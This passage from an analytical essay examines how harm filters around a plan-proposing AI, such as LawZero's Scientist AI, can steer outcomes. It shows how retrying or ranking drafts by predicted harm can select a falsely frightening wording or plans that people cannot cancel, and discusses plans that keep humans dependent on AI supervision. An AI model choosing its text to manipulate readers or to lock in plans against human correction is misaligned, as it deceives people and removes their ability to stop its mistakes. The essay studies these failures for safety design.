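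The predictions themselves were often poor. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded tasks and found that a model could have high overall accuracy and still miss many dangers. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that calls all of them safe is right 95 per cent of the time. Several models also found a much smaller share of the risky actions when they had to predict more than one action ahead. This is a bad sign for plans, whose worst effects may come years after someone reads them.

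When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictor's explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score surprisingly rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. When they inverted the predictions, safety rose to 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule. A filter for plans could look safe for the same reason, because a filter that withheld every plan would never release a dangerous one. Its designers would need to measure how many good plans it releases and compare it with a filter that withholds the same number of plans at random.

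Accurate predictions weren't enough either. In another test, Zhao and colleagues ran each of Qwen's proposed actions in an isolated copy of the computer system and gave the checker the real result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, because later actions still broke rules. A plan filter would be worse off, because nobody can test releasing a text on a copy of the public.

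### Which filter catches which harm

The filters differ in how well they deal with dangerous knowledge, misleading wording and partial use:

| | Dangerous knowledge | Misleading wording | Partial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted answers | Yes, if no answer on the list teaches anything dangerous | Largely, since the designers choose the wording in advance | No |
| Safe-completion training | Yes, as far as the policy describes it | Only if the policy covers it | Only if the policy covers it |
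| Prediction of harm from release | Yes, if it leads to a named harm that the predictor foresees | Only if the wording makes a named harm much more likely | Yes, if it leads to a named harm that the predictor foresees |

The simpler filters may be enough for dangerous knowledge. Releasing the plan for the dam would be worth 38 instead of 8 if the plan left out the sentence about the weak point and nothing else changed.

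Misleading wording is the hardest of the three to catch by predicting harm, because the filter compares releasing each text with releasing nothing, rather than with releasing a fairer version. Suppose a fair description of a plan raises the chance of some harm from 20 to 21 per cent, and a slanted one raises it to 25 per cent. With α at 0.5, both pass. A rule requiring reports to state both survivors and deaths would work better here, and it needs no prediction.

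Only the harm predictor takes partial use into account without someone having to anticipate it in a rule. Suppose the named harm is "the dam fails" and that its chance under silence is 2 per cent. If the town reads the plan, there is a 50 per cent chance that it rebuilds the dam fully, which lowers the chance of failure to 0.5 per cent. There is a 30 per cent chance that it stops halfway, which raises it to 10 per cent. Otherwise the town rejects the plan and nothing changes. The chance of failure after release is then

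0.5 · 0.5% + 0.3 · 10% + 0.2 · 2% = 3.65%

Even after an editor has removed the sentence about the weak point, the rise in log-odds is 0.62, so the filter withholds the plan. But releasing the edited plan is worth 38 more than withholding it, because a finished dam would do the town so much good. The filter counts only the failures, so the town avoids the danger but goes without the dam.

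## Whether a filter turns the system back into one that steers outcomes

A hypothetical plan evaluator has no incentive to manipulate its readers because it ignores how they react. A delivery-aware filter has to predict their reactions. It releases the plan for the dam if it predicts that the town will keep the text in a safe, and withholds the same text if it predicts that someone will sell it to a saboteur. Together, the evaluator and the filter therefore steer outcomes, because they choose their output partly for its effects on the world. A designer who doesn't want the system to state dangerous plans seems to need it to consider the effects of stating them, which the hypothetical design leaves out.

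LawZero is a research organisation where Yoshua Bengio and several of his co-authors work, and Scientist AI is their name for the system that combines their predictor with the code that decides what to release. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* defines a system as caring about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in some way. By this definition, the predictor doesn't care about the consequences of its answers until it is combined with the filter.

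### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues agree that the filter is sensitive to consequences and say this is intentional. They respond to the dilemma by keeping this sensitivity in explicit code outside the predictor, where people can read and change the rule.

These plan evaluators rely on consequence-invariant training to produce a predictor with no preferences about outcomes. The training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the real, predicted or desired effects of its answers. This restriction applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the predictor and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep.

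LawZero illustrates the danger with a football player for Brazil who wants to forecast the World Cup correctly. The player can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. The predictor can't improve its score this way during training, because the score depends only on a fixed set of past records, which its answers can't change. It can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, since the causes that explain past events also operate after it answers.

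Under the ban, developers cannot compare several versions in use and keep the one whose forecasts or customers did best, which is a common way to improve a product. They can still add what happened after a release to a later data set, as ordinary records for a new training run.

Bengio and colleagues define invariance with a kind of relabelling. Imagine swapping possible futures, for example by exchanging heads and tails in every future coin toss, while leaving the past and all the starting probabilities as they are. Let *σ* be a relabelling of this kind, and let *Q*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the predictor gives to *y* when *x* is true. The predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such *σ*,

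*Q*(*σy* | *σx*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*)

A training score is invariant if a predictor's mark stays the same when the labels of two outcomes are swapped. A predictor trained with such a score can't favour one of two futures that differ only in those labels. Suppose a score gives one of two equally accurate predictors a higher mark because that predictor's answers tend to bring about outcome A instead of an equally likely outcome B. Swapping A and B would give the other predictor the higher mark, so this score isn't invariant.

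Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal target of training, the probabilities that follow from the evidence by Bayes' rule, has this property. They require invariance only of the training, because an untrained predictor makes lopsided errors and would almost certainly fail that requirement. They also concede that invariance is difficult to certify by watching a system from outside.

### A counter that obeys its forecasts

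Bengio and colleagues describe a random walk to show what the definition rules out. A counter moves one step up or down at a time, and before each step the predictor announces the chance of a step up. Any chance it announces between 25 and 75 per cent becomes the true chance, so every forecast in that range is correct. The predictor could therefore drive the counter to +10 while remaining accurate, by announcing 75 per cent whenever the counter is below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it is above.

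An invariant predictor can't do this. Exchanging up and down turns the walk into its mirror image, so the predictor has to give a step up from any position the same chance as a step down from the opposite position. If *b*(*z*) is the amount by which the announced chance of a step up from position *z* exceeds 50 per cent, the condition is

*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*)

A predictor that announces 75 per cent at +5 must announce 25 per cent at −5, which sends the counter towards −10. At zero it must announce exactly 50 per cent. It can still push the counter away from zero, but a counter that starts at zero is as likely to end up near −10 as near +10. In a variant where the counter moves round a circle from a random starting point, an invariant predictor can't drive it towards any particular position.

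Bengio and colleagues state two limitations. A target that the mirror leaves in place has no protection. Announcing 75 per cent below zero and 25 per cent above it satisfies the condition, and it holds the counter near zero. The strength of the protection also depends on how many relabellings turn an outcome into a different one that the predictor's language can describe, which they don't analyse. (The example also assumes that, before training, all possible forecasts were equally likely.)

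Both limitations matter for plans. The evidence makes "the town keeps its old dam" and "the town rebuilds its dam" unequally likely, so they aren't mirror images, and the definition may allow a predictor to treat them differently. The present state of affairs may also be a zero point, in which case the definition wouldn't exclude a predictor that tends to keep things as they are. The case for a neutral predictor therefore depends less on the symmetry than on the fact that training never rewards the predictor for consequences.

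### An audited choice is still a choice

Even when the predictor is perfectly neutral, the code around it chooses what to release. Bengio and colleagues require every such choice to follow explicit, audited criteria. This requirement covers withholding an answer and choosing between several answers that are all consistent with their own effects. The code may judge answers by their fit to fixed data, by fixed tests or by the predictor's estimates of harm.

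For example, if a predictor has two self-fulfilling forecasts of a bank run, the requirement allows the code to pick the lower one because it is safer. This is sensible, but it also steers the outcome, since the system announces that forecast for the effect the announcement will have.

The audit is useful because people can read a written rule, object to it and replace it, which they can't do with an aim that training has left somewhere in a neural network. But approving a rule doesn't mean approving every text that satisfies it. The rule "Release the draft with the lowest predicted harm" is short and sounds harmless, but which drafts it favours depends on what frightens, bores or misleads their readers, none of which is in the rule.

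The reply is also more convincing for probabilities than for plans. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. The filter estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to a harm its designers have named, and returns "no prediction". Only one number honestly reports the prediction, so the filter can only release it or withhold it. A plan can be worded honestly in a huge number of ways, and dishonestly in even more, so code that may choose the wording has far more room to steer outcomes.

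An earlier version of the proposal also used the filter only to withhold predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggested that a second copy of the system should block any prediction that would influence the world in a way that violates ethical guidelines, for example by swaying an election.

When *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* appeared on the forum LessWrong, readers argued about whether such a system stays harmless once people follow its plans. One wrote that the system becomes an agent if anyone acts on its advice in any way. Another replied that this depends on how people build the system and what it tries to do, not on what they do with its outputs.

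The second commenter went on to offer a useful test. Powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes even if people try to prevent them, so the outputs have to change when people plan to respond differently. An oracle chooses its outputs by a criterion such as truth, which stays the same whatever people intend to do. (The commenter left self-fulfilling prophecies aside.)

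Critics doubted that there is such a clear line between these systems and agents. One pointed out that a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone labels its outputs "moves". Raymond D thought people could easily turn an oracle into an agent by accident once its outputs affect the world in any consistent way, even without a feedback loop. He wrote that people can choose to create agents, but he wasn't sure that they can easily choose not to. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* predicts that the design will have the same kind of alignment failures as agents. The defender accepted that plans carry some agency, but found them much less worrying than a system that acts and keeps observing the results.

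A hypothetical plan evaluator passes the defender's test because it ranks plans the same way for careful and reckless readers, but every delivery-aware filter fails because its purpose is to respond to what readers will do. How the filter can respond is important, because one that can only withhold a plan has much less influence than one that can search for a different text.

### Five ways to use a filter

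Designers can connect a filter to a plan evaluator in at least five ways, listed here from the least steering to the most:

1. **Single veto.** The evaluator puts forward one text. If it fails, the system says nothing.
2. **Retrying.** If a text fails, the evaluator puts forward its next-best one, and so on until a text passes.
3. **Ranking by harm.** The evaluator produces many drafts, and the system releases the one with the lowest predicted harm.
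4. **Scoring uptake.** The system also gives a draft credit for the chance that people will carry out the plan.
5. **Training on verdicts.** Developers use the filter's decisions to train the program that writes the plans.

The order isn't exact, because retrying a million times can involve more selection than ranking ten drafts by harm. To compare such cases, a designer needs a measure of how strongly a filter selects.

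### Counting bits of selection

Let *p*(*m*) be the chance that the evaluator puts forward the text *m*. With a single veto, the chance of releasing *m* is still *p*(*m*) if *m* passes the filter and zero if it doesn't, so the filter makes no text more likely.

Retrying is different. If each draft is a fresh random one and the system continues until one passes, the chance of releasing a passing text rises to *p*(*m*)/*a*. Counting one bit for each doubling gives

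bits of selection = −log₂(*a*)

A filter adds about 0.01 bits of selection if it passes 99 per cent of drafts, 1 bit if it passes half, and about 10 bits if it passes 0.1 per cent. Capping the number of drafts also limits the selection. With at most *k* drafts, no text can become more than *k* times as likely, so the filter adds at most log₂(*k*) bits. The same limit applies to choosing the least harmful of *k* random drafts.

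These bits are dangerous when a text can pass by manipulating its readers. Suppose that one draft in 1,000 does so and always passes, while honest drafts pass at different rates depending on how strict the filter is:

| Honest drafts that pass | All drafts that pass | Bits of selection | Manipulative share of releases when retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.2% |
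| 1% | 1.1% | 6.5 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9.0 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 9.8 | 91% |

The drafts are the same in every row, and the evaluator never aims to manipulate anyone. A stricter filter with retries discards the honest drafts. With a single veto, the chance that a request ends in a manipulative text is 0.1 per cent in every row.

Retrying also makes accidental errors in the harm predictions more likely to let a dangerous plan through. Suppose every possible draft of a plan is too dangerous to release, but the predictor underestimates the harm of one draft in 1,000 by enough to let it pass. A system that stops after one vetoed draft releases a dangerous text once in 1,000 requests. A system that can try up to 1,000 drafts does so in about 63 per cent of requests.

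Bengio and colleagues accept an imperfect definition of harm because no part of their system searches for gaps in it. Retrying and ranking by harm both weaken this argument because they amount to such a search, even if neither the evaluator nor the predictor has a goal that depends on the result.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Ten bits of selection have more power when a capable planner has already narrowed the options, because every plan left on the shortlist would have large effects. The planner's search involves more selection than that, since picking the best 1,000 plans out of a billion takes about 20 bits. Similarly, the final choice between two candidates in a presidential election takes a single bit, although millions of people were eligible to stand.

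An evaluator could propose 1,000 plans for reforming a country's economy that are all excellent by its utility function but differ enormously in who ends up with power. The filter's ten bits of selection are enough to single out any one of them. If "riots" is a named harm, a filter that ranks plans by harm may select the plan under which nobody can protest.

Even a single veto involves some steering across many requests. A newspaper that prints only polls in which its favourite party leads misleads its readers, even if it prints nothing false. Similarly, a filter that withholds the forecasts most likely to cause unrest could leave the public with a one-sided sample. People who see only the released texts see the same selected sample that retrying would give them. They have some protection if the system announces each refusal, because they know that something is missing. Each text they read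 is still one that the evaluator would have put forward anyway.

### Three wordings of one plan

A small example shows how the arrangements differ in practice. A town asks how to prevent floods, and the evaluator recommends rebuilding the dam. The filter withholds any text that gives saboteurs more than a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying it. (For simplicity, the limit applies to the chance itself instead of its log-odds.) Three wordings are available:

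| Wording | Execution value | Predicted chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 0.3% |
| Weak point left out | 90 | 0.05% |
| Plain, with a false warning that the site is poisonous | 100 | 0.01% |

Leaving out the weak point lowers the evaluator's score by 10, because the builders have to find it themselves. The false warning doesn't lower the score, which is calculated as if the builders will carry out the plan whatever they have read. In reality, the warning would scare off the builders as well as the saboteurs.

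Suppose the evaluator proposes the plain wording first. If the filter has a single veto, it blocks that wording and the town gets nothing. If the evaluator retries, it moves on to the option with the next-highest score, the false warning, and the filter lets it through. Ranking by harm also selects the false warning, because its figure of 0.01 per cent is the lowest in the table.

No part of the system has malfunctioned. The evaluator ranks plans by execution value, and the predictor correctly predicts that the warning will keep saboteurs away. An auditor who read the rule would find only a limit on sabotage. The lie reaches the town because the rule favors anything that lowers the chance of sabotage, including frightening people.

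Of the three versions, scoring uptake picks the one that leaves out the weak point, which would have been best for the town. If half of all towns would carry out the plan after reading either honest wording, and the false warning would scare off all but one in 100, the passing texts score 45 and 1. But scoring uptake has the same weakness here as in the case of the false flood warning for the river banks. Adding an invented storm forecast to the chosen version would raise its score to 72 if the forecast frightened 80 per cent of towns into carrying out the plan.

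Designers could use the predictor to check that every sentence is true before they check for harm. Truth doesn't depend on how readers react, so this check adds no steering, and it removes both lies. A true but irrelevant sentence could still pass. If two workers died while building the original dam, mentioning their deaths might deter both saboteurs and builders, and ranking by harm would favour a text that mentioned them. Path-specific objectives could remove the reward for changing readers' minds, but the filter would then also miss harm from what readers learn.

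### Training the writer on the verdicts

Training the writing program on the filter's verdicts changes which drafts it produces, whereas filtering alone only chooses among existing drafts. In the example, the program could learn that alarming claims get plans approved, and would then include such claims from the start.

Training can also reach texts that retrying would almost never find. If one draft in a million passes, the system needs about a million attempts on average to find one. But a harm predictor gives a graded estimate, so training can reward small improvements. If each round of training doubles the share of drafts that pass, about 20 rounds raise that share from one in a million to nearly all.

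The measure of selection, −log₂(*a*), becomes misleading once the writer has been trained on the verdicts and nearly every draft passes. It is then close to zero, and operators who see few vetoes may conclude that the planner has become safe. But the selection now happens in the writer's training, which the measure does not include. To detect it, operators would have to compare the trained writer's drafts with those of a copy that never saw the verdicts.

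Bengio and colleagues rule out such feedback for the predictor itself because they warn that training it through interaction, with feedback from the results, would bring back the selection pressure that their design removes. They also rule out feedback from predicted consequences, so a predictor may not learn from its own filter's decisions. The requirement does not cover a separate program that writes plans, even though that program writes the text people read.

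OpenAI's safe-completion training resembles this arrangement in a milder form. Its safety grader doesn't predict what a particular reader will do, so scaring readers with a lie does less to raise the score, unless the grader rates the lie as making a harmful act harder.

### Plans that nobody will stop

Armstrong concluded from his list of people to kill that a tool can offer only plans that nobody will want to stop until it is too late. This applies to any system that takes into account whether people will adopt its plans. He added that the users of such a system are in effect asking for seductive plans.

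Suppose the town can rebuild its dam under one of two contracts. The first lets the town cancel at any stage without loss. It is worth 100 if the town finishes, and half of all towns would. The second requires full payment in advance and forbids cancellation. It is worth 80 if the town finishes, and 95 per cent of towns would. A hypothetical plan evaluator scores each contract as if the town will finish, so it ranks the first higher, by 100 to 80. A system that scores uptake multiplies each value by the chance of finishing, so it ranks the second higher, by 76 to 50.

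People who cancel often have a good reason. For example, they may discover during the work that the new reservoir will flood a village, which the utility function doesn't account for. Stopping corrects the planner's mistake, but a system that scores uptake treats it as a loss to avoid.

A filter that looks only at harm can have the same bias. In the earlier calculation for the dam, releasing the edited plan raised the chance of failure from 2 to 3.65 per cent, because 30 per cent of towns would stop halfway and leave a weak dam. Suppose a binding contract reduces that share to 3 per cent, while 77 per cent finish and 20 per cent still reject the plan. The chance of failure is then

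0.77 · 0.5% + 0.03 · 10% + 0.2 · 2% = 1.1%

This is lower than if the system said nothing, so the filter releases the binding version of the plan. If the system retries after the filter blocks the ordinary version, it will eventually recommend a plan that the town can't stop, even though nobody told it to value having its plans adopted.

Armstrong also thought that a planner would favour plans that bring people back to it for advice, because most plans work better with a capable AI supervising them. This part of his argument doesn't depend on counting uptake. If supervision by the AI is a step in the plan, it raises the plan's execution value too, so even a hypothetical plan evaluator would favour such a plan. A filter could help if its designers named the loss of human oversight as a harm.

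A filter that also considered benefits would no longer withhold plans that do far more good than harm. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a version of Scientist AI that estimates the likely benefits of an action as well as its harms, for example before an agent installs a software patch. A patch works whether or not anyone finds it persuasive, but the benefit of a plan depends on whether people carry it out. A filter that gives plans credit for their benefits is therefore scoring them on how likely people are to do so.

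### Keeping the steering small

A filter adds the least steering when the system says nothing after a veto. In the dam example, the town then loses the version without the weak point, which is worth 45 on average if half of all towns would carry it out. The average loss per request depends on how often the filter blocks a plan. If each blocked plan would have been worth 45, the loss is 0.45 per request when the filter blocks one plan in 100, and 22.5 when it blocks half. A high pass rate therefore keeps both the loss and the amount of selection low. But if the best plans tend to be the most dangerous to state, the filter will block many of the plans that people want most.

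Designers can recover some of this value with a short, fixed list of versions. The system could try the full text, then the text without sensitive details, and then a one-sentence description, and release the first that passes the filter. The choice among three versions carries at most log₂(3), or about 1.6, bits, and no version contains a sentence that the system added for its effect. In the dam example, the town gets the version worth 90. The filter then controls how much the system says, but not the wording. Omissions can also mislead, so the rule for shortening would have to keep every warning about risks to the readers.

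The program that writes the plans must also receive no information about the filter's verdicts. As a result, it will go on producing texts that fail, and developers can't use the most obvious data for improving it. Engineers also have to avoid reading the blocked drafts and adjusting the planner's instructions until more drafts pass, because that amounts to training the planner on the verdicts by hand. They can correct a planner that names weak points too freely, but they should do so by writing a rule about weak points and then checking that the new drafts aren't just more frightening.

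The filter should count harms and ignore benefits, for the reasons in Armstrong's argument. As a result, it will sometimes withhold a plan that would save the town. People can overrule it in such cases, so someone accountable still judges the benefits, but they have to read the dangerous text first.

Users can undo all of these precautions by retrying themselves. Someone who receives a refusal can rephrase the request until a text passes, and enough attempts turn a single veto into a system that retries. Operators can count repeated requests on the same subject towards one limit, but this also shuts out honest users who phrased their question badly. The limit is hard to enforce if several users coordinate or one user opens several accounts.

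Commercial pressure works against most of these conditions, because a planner that often gives no answer is less useful than one that finds another way to answer. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, says the main practical objection to Scientist AI is that the world wants agents and Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio now believes developers can turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its guarantees, but the published theorem doesn't yet show this. It bounds the danger from the predictor when the surrounding code releases or withholds each answer, and Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built on the predictor to later work.
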